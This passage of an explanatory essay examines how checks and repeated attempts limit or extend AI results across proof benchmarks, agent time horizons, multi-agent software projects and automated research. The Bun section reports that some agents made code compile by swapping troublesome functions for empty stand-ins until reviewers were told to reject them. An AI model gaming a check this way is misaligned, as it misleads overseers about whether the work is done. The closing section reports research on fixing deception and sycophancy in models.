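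They also calculated the best number of attempts when a correct program earns one point and a wrong one loses some number of points. It was often five or fewer, even when computing was free. A model solves the easy exercises within a few attempts, so most programs accepted later are for hard exercises, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. With the check from the earlier example, and one point lost for each wrong program, another attempt is worth making only on exercises that the model solves more than about 2% of the time. When a wrong program loses more points than a correct one earns, the best number of attempts for a weak model can be zero.

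These results come from 2024 models and tests written by people. A subset of exercises with poor tests caused most of the effect, so better tests would remove much of it. Stroebl and colleagues left open whether models can write those tests themselves.

A stronger model doesn't remove the need for better tests, because its mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar calculated the share of each model's wrong HumanEval programs that passed the original tests, and it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program, then at Iyengar's rates about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong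 model writes far fewer wrong programs.

### Choosing the highest score

When a check only accepts or rejects, the success rate on a given problem levels off as the number of attempts grows. If the check gives scores and the developer submits the highest-scoring candidate, the success rate can fall with more attempts. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains when this happens.

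Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers one with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average, choosing the higher of two scores beats picking at random. But if the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, the best wrong score grows faster than the best correct score as attempts accumulate. The wrong one catches up after roughly

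$$n^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

attempts, and the chance of choosing a correct answer then declines toward zero.

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. The turning point comes at about 3,000 attempts if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, and at about 7 if it is 1.5. The formula is only a rough guide, but it shows that a check that works well on ten candidates may be harmful on ten thousand. The top compound in a huge drug screen can be a false signal for much the same reason.

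Real scoring systems vary a lot in how well they pick correct answers. Iyengar looked at Weaver, which combines the scores of many imperfect checks. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when using the model judges. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than using a single judge's verdict.

### Formal proofs and FrontierMath Erdős

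Mathematics has a much better check. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small program, verifies every step. The false-accept rate $f$ is practically zero, which makes $a/s$ equal to 1, so with enough attempts the model will solve any problem for which it has a chance of writing a valid proof.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested how well this works on unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026. Each was important enough that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An AI agent had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with no human help.

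The agent worked on its own copy of the software and submitted only the text of its proof. A separate program called Comparator then did the following:

1. It compiled the submission in an isolated environment, so that hidden code couldn't change the verdict.
2. It confirmed that the theorem, and every definition the theorem relied on, matched the trusted version exactly.
3. It rejected any proof that assumed more than Lean's three standard axioms.
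4. It ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again.

Users must still trust Lean, Comparator and the formal statement of each conjecture. AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements, which Bloom then reviewed. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledges that Lean surely has bugs, but expects it to accept false proofs extremely rarely.

Five models each got one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none. An attempt could include many trials, because the agent could run Lean on its work any number of times. Astra's failed attempts went over budget, using more than $540 each, because OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, but Adamczewski and Bloom counted only solutions that cost $300 or less.

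They also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, which brought the total to five:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

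Repeated attempts produced solutions to problems 548 and 571, each of which Astra solved only once in three attempts. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Some of the extra money went on solving problems 74 and 126 again, and those two problems account for 10 of the 14 successes.

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, between two and five at each, and every attempt failed. If its average chance of success had been 2% per attempt, it would have had about a 97% chance of at least one success. More attempts might still prove any particular one of these conjectures, because a model with a 20% chance per attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time. With a perfect check, the main obstacle is how rarely the model finds a proof.

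Other attempts have since solved more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's release that month of over 700 proofs. The success rate behind results like these is hard to work out. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announcements of AI proofs often mention only the solved problems and leave out the number of attempts and the cost.

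Even a perfect check can make a problem harder, because the solution has to be in a form the check can process. OpenAI's proof about the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines were needed because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before writing it in Lean. In the formula, this is a low $t$, which leaves the ceiling at 100% but increases the number of attempts needed.

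The benchmark also starts from problems that people had already judged worth solving. Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says he often finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them. A proof checker can't test whether a theorem is interesting. Mathematicians also have to work out what the new proofs contribute, and they had barely begun to do so when the paper appeared.

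### AlphaEvolve and the use of earlier attempts

In simple repeated sampling, the thousandth attempt gains nothing from the first 999. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, instead gives a language model its best earlier programs to improve. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe it, the process works like this:

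1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs from its database and asks language models to modify them.
3. It compiles and runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, and the process repeats.

If AlphaEvolve always built on the single best program, its search could get stuck at a local optimum. It therefore keeps some variety. It can divide the programs into separate populations, or keep strong programs of different lengths and levels of complexity.

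Building on earlier attempts can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose an improvement takes two changes, and the model finds each of them once in a hundred tries. It would make both at once about once in 10,000 tries. If the first change raises the score, AlphaEvolve can keep it and then look for the second, so finding both takes about 200 tries. This requires a test that gives partial credit. Comparator only accepts or rejects a finished proof, so it can't identify which of two failed proofs came closer.

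AlphaEvolve suits problems where the quality of a solution is easy to calculate, such as making code run faster. It has also produced new mathematical constructions. But it improves only what the evaluator measures, so writing a good evaluator takes skill. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematics, found that experts spent many months learning which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Often they could specify the problem properly only after seeing the first results.

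## Long software projects: retrying the whole task or checking each step

A large software project can take a team a year, so an agent that attempts one has many more chances to go wrong than it would on a short programming exercise. How much retries can help depends on how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting in minutes of the time a person would need. If $T$ is the agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

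$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}.$$

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work if the work consists of many steps in a row, each step carries the same small risk of a mistake, and one mistake ruins the whole result. Under the same assumptions, the agent succeeds with probability $2^{-k}$ on a task $k$ times as long as its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

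Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable parameters instead of one. Ord's curve also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is 32% of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise.

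Other measurements fit a constant failure rate less well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, where a constant failure rate implies about three times. The gap is larger for some newer models. In METR's data as of October 2026, reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. A constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at nearly 4 hours. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5 to 61 hours.

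People also do better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. In METR's data they completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which implies a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, which looks like a slip, because under his own rule doubling the length squares the chance of success.)

### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

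Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. Written in terms of the horizon, it is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^{\kappa}}.$$

The failure rate is constant if $\kappa$ is 1 and falls during the task if $\kappa$ is below 1. Hamilton estimated $\kappa$ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and stopped assuming a constant failure rate.

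But Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. It will complete 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. A single constant rate that matched the 72% would predict less than 4% success at ten hours, so the failure rate seems to fall even though it never changes within any task.

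Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. Zhao analyzed METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the rate even seemed to rise, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. This result relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in METR's newer data it depends on how METR obtained the human times.

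### One long task or ten short ones

Suppose a task is ten times as long as an agent's horizon. At a constant failure rate, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, and it takes about 710 independent attempts to have a 50% chance of at least one success. If every attempt runs to the end, that is 7,100 horizon-lengths of work. A falling failure rate makes the odds much better:

| Failure rate | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts for a 50% chance |
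|---|---|---|
| Constant ($\kappa$ = 1) | 0.1% | 710 |
| $\kappa$ = 0.9 | 0.4% | 171 |
| $\kappa$ = 0.6 | 6.3% | 11 |
| $\kappa$ = 0.37, the estimate for people | 20% | 4 |

Now suppose someone can divide the task into ten pieces, each one horizon long, and check each piece separately. Each attempt at a piece succeeds half the time, so a piece takes two attempts on average. The whole task takes about 20 attempts, or 20 horizon-lengths of work, even at a constant failure rate.

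The saving comes from checking each piece, so that only the pieces that fail have to be redone. If an agent made two attempts at each of the ten pieces with no check until the end, there would be 1,024 ways to combine the results, and someone would have to test whole combinations to find a good one. Dividing the task without checking the pieces could even lower the chance of success. If the failure rate does fall within a task, with $\kappa$ = 0.6, one agent working straight through succeeds 6.3% of the time. Ten fresh agents that do one piece each all succeed only 0.1% of the time, because each starts at the high early failure rate.

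Abandoning bad attempts early also requires checking for mistakes. At a constant failure rate, an attempt that stops as soon as it goes wrong lasts only 1.4 horizon-lengths on average, which would cut the 7,100 to about 1,000. But anyone who can notice the mistake could usually go back to the last good point instead of starting again.

The figure of 710 also assumes that attempts are independent. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, which grouped repeated runs by the same agent on the same task. In 83% of these groups, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. So 710 attempts would probably give less than a 50% chance of at least one success.

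The ten-piece version is optimistic too. A faulty check limits how often each piece is right, just as it does for a single program, and the errors multiply. If 5% of the accepted pieces are wrong, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. Somebody also has to know how to divide the task before the work starts.

### A million steps with a vote on each

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into the smallest possible steps. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A solution with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and they allowed no mistakes. Language models that try to write out the whole solution usually fail beyond five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves.

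Their system handled each move as follows:

1. It gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position.
2. It threw away any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong.
3. It repeated the question until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
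4. It passed the winning position on to a fresh copy of the model for the next move.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. If an answer needs a lead of $d$ votes, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}.$$

Meyerson and colleagues observed roughly one error per thousand short answers. At that rate, a million steps without voting would almost certainly include a mistake. Requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. The system solved the puzzle without an error. A few moves took many more votes than the rest, including one that took 18 rounds, so the model's mistakes weren't entirely independent.

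The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, so the total cost grows in proportion to $s \ln s$. At the same error rate, a billion steps would need a lead of only four votes. But the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps each agent takes before a vote, because the agents' answers must match and long sequences of moves rarely do. If each agent takes $m$ steps, the cost includes a factor of $1/p^{m-1}$, which is about 2.7 for a thousand steps and 22,000 for ten thousand.

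Voting worked here without any outside check because the right answer to each small question was by far the most common one. Meyerson and colleagues ensured this partly by putting the winning strategy in every prompt, so their system had to apply a strategy a million times but never had to find one. They acknowledge this limit and point out that language models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody supplies it. That is a weak defense, since the puzzle and its solution are well known. They also describe promising early experiments on multiplying large numbers, in which agents vote on how to divide the problem. It is still unclear which important tasks can be divided into steps this small.

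### Current time horizons and a year of work

The longest time horizon METR has published is at least 16 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain runs. All the tasks in METR's original suite were scored automatically, so the horizons may be shorter for work that is harder to check.

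Even 16 hours is short compared with a large project. Suppose a programmer would need a year, or about 2,000 hours, to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. That is about 167 times the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6. At a constant failure rate, the model's chance of completing the project in one attempt would be about 1 in $10^{50}$. With $\kappa$ = 0.6, it would be only about 1 in 3 million. Yet a team of agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a working compiler in early 2026.

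### A C compiler written by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project that Carlini ran at Anthropic. For two weeks, 16 agents worked in parallel on a C compiler. They wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, using just under $20,000 of computing, or about $10 per session. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

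No agent was in charge. Each one picked a problem and wrote a small file to keep other agents from taking it. It then fixed the problem, merged its work with the other agents' work, and started again in a fresh session. This worked well while there were hundreds of failing tests, because each agent could work on a different one.

The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel, because building it was one huge task. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay among the files that the agents' compiler had handled, and further tests could narrow it down. Each agent could then work on different files. Some pairs of files still failed together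 despite working separately, so the agents also needed tests that could find these pairs.

Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes Carlini's supervision as minimal. That is fair for the agents' daily work, but Carlini put most of his effort into their tests and environment. He chose the project and some of the design, found good test suites, and wrote new tests when he saw the agents making new kinds of mistakes. He also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code.

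Good checks weren't enough for weaker models. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that could pass large test suites, but that compiler still couldn't compile any large real project.

The finished compiler also had serious faults. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because the agents couldn't make their own code for that stage small enough. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. The ten-piece example doesn't account for this, because it assumes that later work never breaks a finished piece.

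### Bun's translation from Zig to Rust

Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes regularly caused leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that a small team would have needed a year to translate the 535,496 lines of code. With a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, the translation took 11 days in May 2026.

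Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents working at once. Each stage had its own check:

| Stage | Check |
|---|---|
| Translate 1,448 files | Two reviewing agents for every agent that wrote code |
| Make the code compile | The Rust compiler, which reported about 16,000 errors |
| Make the basic commands run | Whether the program crashed |
| Make the whole program behave as before | Bun's existing test suite, which makes a million comparisons |

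The reviewing agents saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught bugs that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Later, the test suite gave steady feedback. Two days after its first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

Sumner made the main decisions himself. He chose to translate everything at once, copy the old structure closely, and improve the style later. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on the other 1,445. For most of the 11 days, he watched the workflows and changed their instructions when something went wrong. For example, agents whose job was to make the code compile replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepted these, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject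 suspicious workarounds.

Passing the old tests doesn't show that the rewrite achieved its purpose of reducing crashes, because the Zig version had the same test suite and still crashed. Using the Rust version widely is a better test. The close translation also kept some code that Rust labels "unsafe", where its compiler can't guarantee that memory is handled correctly, and Sumner planned to reduce this gradually. Willison (2026) found that by 19 July the Rust version was running on millions of devices inside Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, but Bun had not yet put it in a regular release.

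Carlini and Sumner both work for Anthropic, which sells the models they used, and people are more likely to write about projects that worked. Their accounts show that projects like these are possible, but not how often they succeed.

### Software with no reference to copy

Both projects had an unusually clear target. Carlini could compare the new compiler with GCC, and Sumner had a complete working version of Bun. Someone who builds a new product has to decide what it should do before anyone can write a test for it. Agents are weaker without a clear target. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* noted that they struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to look for information, although it studied much older models. Redwood Research's estimate that agents have much longer time horizons on easily verified tasks also supports this.

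Agents can write tests for new software, but an agent that misunderstands what the customer wants may build that mistake into both the program and its tests. A reviewing agent can find a memory error without knowing what the program is for, but it can't tell whether a feature is worth having, and customers may take months to show whether it is. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code of Carlini's compiler. As Willison (2026) summarizes his review, AI automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

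Design decisions are hard to test because their effects can take years to appear. Sumner chose Zig in 2021, after a page of documentation impressed him, and learned over the next five years what crashes would result. No quick trial in 2021 would have shown him this. But the rewrite still supports the case for cheap labor, which made a bad choice much easier to undo. Sumner writes that, until very recently, the choice of language was a one-way decision for a project like Bun. Foresight matters less if a team can reverse such a decision in 11 days. Sumner's team could do so largely because the tests were written in TypeScript, so they still worked when the language underneath changed.

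## Autoresearch: hundreds of five-minute experiments on a small language model

Someone who wants a language model to learn faster has to change something in the training process, train the model again and see whether it does better, because there is no finished version to copy. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, gave this routine to an AI agent and let it run for two days.

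### How autoresearch works

Karpathy called his system autoresearch. It works on a small language model with only 630 lines of training code, as Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, describes. The agent follows written instructions and repeats these steps:

1. It looks at the code and the earlier results, and changes something in the code.
2. It trains the model for five minutes on one GPU (the kind of chip that most AI runs on).
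3. It reads off the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on.
4. If the loss has fallen, it keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

Every trial gets the same five minutes, so the agent can compare very different changes directly. For example, a bigger model may learn more from each sentence, but it gets through fewer sentences in five minutes, and the loss reflects both effects. Like AlphaEvolve, the agent builds on its earlier successes.

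If the GPU costs $3 an hour, a trial costs 25 cents, plus the cost of running the agent. A bad change wastes five minutes, and the agent can undo it completely.

The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Karpathy then applied those 20 to a model with twice as many layers. The time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%, according to gu-log's blog post *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*. About 3% of the changes helped, a lower success rate than Bing's engineers had, but that hardly matters at 25 cents a trial. A person trying ten changes a day would have needed 70 days to test them all.

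Karpathy had already tuned this code carefully by hand. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) retells his account of what the agent changed:

- It added a missing multiplier to the attention mechanism, which controls how sharply the model concentrates on the most relevant earlier words.
- It applied regularization, which discourages extreme values, to a set of parameters that had none.
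- It adjusted how far back in the text some layers look.
- It corrected the constants in AdamW, the procedure that turns each training signal into a change in the parameters.

Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that AI labs have used for years to tune models automatically. AutoML mostly relies on random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Karpathy replied that older methods were far weaker than an agent that can write any code and learn from previous experiments. His claim is plausible, but a conventional tuning program could also have adjusted the AdamW constants. Giving AutoML the same 700 trials would show how much the language model added.

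### Luck among the accepted changes

Training starts from random numbers set by a value called the seed. Changing the seed changes the loss slightly, but only by chance. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, note that the changes autoresearch accepted included new seeds. In one run the agent replaced seed 42 with 137, but the same change didn't help in a later run.

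Suppose that all 700 changes did nothing, and that the agent kept each one whose loss was the lowest so far. The $k$-th measurement has a $1/k$ chance of being the lowest yet, so after the starting measurement the expected number of accepted changes is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{701} \approx 6.1.$$

The agent would keep about six worthless changes, and its final score would look about three standard deviations better than it really was.

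Karpathy's agent clearly did better than that, because training time also fell on the larger model, where nobody had selected the changes for their results. But the 11% drop is the combined effect of all 20 changes, so a few of them could have produced it while several others did nothing. Retraining with each change on eight new seeds would take about 13 hours on one GPU and identify most of the ones that had only looked good by luck.

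Karpathy called the adjustments "real" but said they were not yet novel, ground-breaking research. He found the agents "cagey" when he gave them open-ended problems.

### The apple-picking model

In an April 2026 METR note, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty explain how AI agents could improve on expert work and still not replace the experts. They compare an agent to a short robot picking apples. The robot is cheap and quick, and it finds apples that people have missed, but it can't reach the top of the tree however long it works.

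Suppose that agents can find a share $L$ of all the possible improvements, and people can find all of them. If $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which they find improvements, the share still left is

$$L e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-L)e^{-r_H x_H}.$$

The first term covers the improvements that both can find, and the second covers those that only people can. Take $L = 0.6$, and let agents find improvements ten times as fast as people for the same money, so that $r_A = 10$ and $r_H = 1$:

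| Spending | Share of improvements left |
|---|---|
| 0.26 on agents | 44% |
| 0.52 on agents | 40% |
| 1 on agents | 40% |
| 1 on people | 37% |
| 0.26 on agents and 0.74 on people | 21% |

Agents make very fast progress at first, but doubling the spending on them from 0.26 gains only four more points, and no amount of spending on them gets below 40%. People working alone overtake agents working alone once each has spent about 0.92. With a budget of 1, it is best to spend 0.26 on agents and the rest on people, because at that split a little more money would bring the same improvement from either.

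The model therefore predicts a jump each time a better agent arrives, then a plateau. It also implies that running an agent twice does not double the labor. Cunningham and Shetty give inconsistent estimates of how much human labor one agent could match in March 2026, "about 1 week" in one place and "around a month" in another, which they call a very loose reading of the evidence.

The model probably overstates what agents can do because it assumes that people find easy and hard improvements at the same rate, so agents can always reach 60% of whatever people have left. In reality people tend to take the easy ones first, and code that experts have worked on for years may have few easy ones left. The model also understates agents in one way, because it leaves out the new improvements that a human discovery can open up for them to find. Finally, it ignores the computing needed for experiments,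 which may limit progress however many agents there are.

### RE-Bench and the nanoGPT speedrun

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, compared people and agents on AI research tasks that are graded with a score instead of a pass or fail. Cunningham and Shetty see roughly the pattern they predict in its results, with agents improving quickly and then leveling off. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an introduction to a podcast interview, taking the best of several independent runs improved the agents' standing significantly, though not to the level of the top human experts. Those agents ran on models that are now two years old, so the level they reached is weak evidence of where current ones would level off.

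The nanoGPT speedrun has a longer history. It is a public competition to train a small model to a fixed validation loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The time was 45 minutes in 2024 and 3 minutes by January 2025, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts. By April 2026 it was 1.4 minutes, after 77 records. Cunningham and Shetty describe where some of the gains came from:

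| Change | Origin | Reduction in training time |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU² and QK-norm | people, using known techniques | 32% |
| FlexAttention | people, using an existing tool | 30% |
| Muon, a new optimizer | people, original research | 21% |
| Skip connections | people, adapting an idea from computer vision | 8% |
| Faster library calls | AI system | about 1.2% |
| Merging two GPU operations | AI system | about 0.9% |

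Only four of the records credited help from AI systems. Muon has since become a standard part of PyTorch, the software that most researchers use to train models, while the AI contributions in the table are routine ways to speed up code. But this comparison is unfair to the agents, because they started after people had worked on the problem for well over a year and made most of the big gains.

### Eighteen models with the same starting point

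Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes a fairer test, in which the agents start where people started. It covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The starting recipe needs 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The agents had no internet access, and knew that a better method existed but not what it was.

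Prime Intellect, an AI company, made it much harder for a lucky seed to count as progress. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times on fixed seeds, and the average loss had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand claims.

| Model | Share of the gap closed after 24 hours | Best result | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
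| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7% | 8% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

Muse Spark made almost no progress after the first day, much as the apple-picking model predicts. Fable 5 doubled its first day's gain over the following week, so any limit it has on this problem is far beyond what it reached in a day.

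These results are noisy. Two runs of the same model typically ended their first day about 54 steps apart, or 8% of the gap. Prime Intellect usually continued only the best of three or more runs. Chance could easily explain the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the one between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

Almost all the models had similar ideas, and the leading ones stayed ahead when Prime Intellect compared models at the same number of experiments. Their advantage came from how they ran the experiments. Weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after one seed, or took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice because of its own bugs. The stronger models repeated borderline experiments on three seeds and retried ideas that had failed under an older recipe. When single changes stopped helping Fable 5, it began testing pairs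 of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

So judgment still mattered a great deal, even when experiments were quick and their results could be checked well. Better judgment here meant knowing how much to believe a new result and which experiment to run next, rather than predicting results years ahead. Both skills are part of what researchers call research taste.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether this was a limit of the models or a result of the speedrun's narrow setting. The agents were also closing a gap that people had already closed, and newer models may have been trained on more of the relevant research. An agent could therefore do very well here without being able to beat the human record.

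### Erdős problems

In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the mathematician Terence Tao described a similar plateau on the Erdős problems. AI had helped solve about fifty of them, and about six hundred were left. Models solved problems with no human help for about a month and then stopped, although Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem. Almost all the solved problems had hardly any literature on them, and the solution usually combined an obscure technique with a known result.

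Tao compared the AI tools to machines that can jump two meters, released in a mountain range with walls of different heights. The machines soon clear the lowest walls, but they leave no partial progress on the higher ones for anyone to build on. He expected the tools to clear a few more walls after the next big advance in the models.

He also put the success rate in systematic studies at 1 to 2% per problem. At that rate, a run through 600 problems would solve 6 to 12 of them, but a mathematician who tries the tool on one favorite problem will almost certainly not get a solution. Running many trials is therefore much more useful to someone who wants any new theorem than to someone who wants a particular one.

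AI systems solved more Erdős problems within months. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that in May a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open problems, or 2.5%. The same month, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, using tools from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it. Erdős had posed the problem in 1946, and mathematicians generally believed his conjecture was true, so this was not an easy problem that everyone had overlooked. Tao's plateau was real, but only for the models of early 2026. In early August, 652 of the problems in Bloom's database were still open.

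### Agents against 28 safety researchers

The best evidence that agents can already match experts comes from AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and obeying disguised harmful requests. They did the work in a fellowship program at Anthropic.

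For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}},$$

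the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed. It combined these with a geometric mean, so a method that improved one benchmark and did nothing for another scored zero. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. Their leading methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

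For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting GPUs, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents could work for the full 48 hours for $960, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

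Anthropic cautions that the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, so it treats the result more as evidence for having agents find promising methods and people refine them than as a direct comparison. This is a big caveat, because the agents' score is the best of about 150 noisy results, while each human idea got a single design. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the test of general abilities, so any valid method with a positive score would have won.

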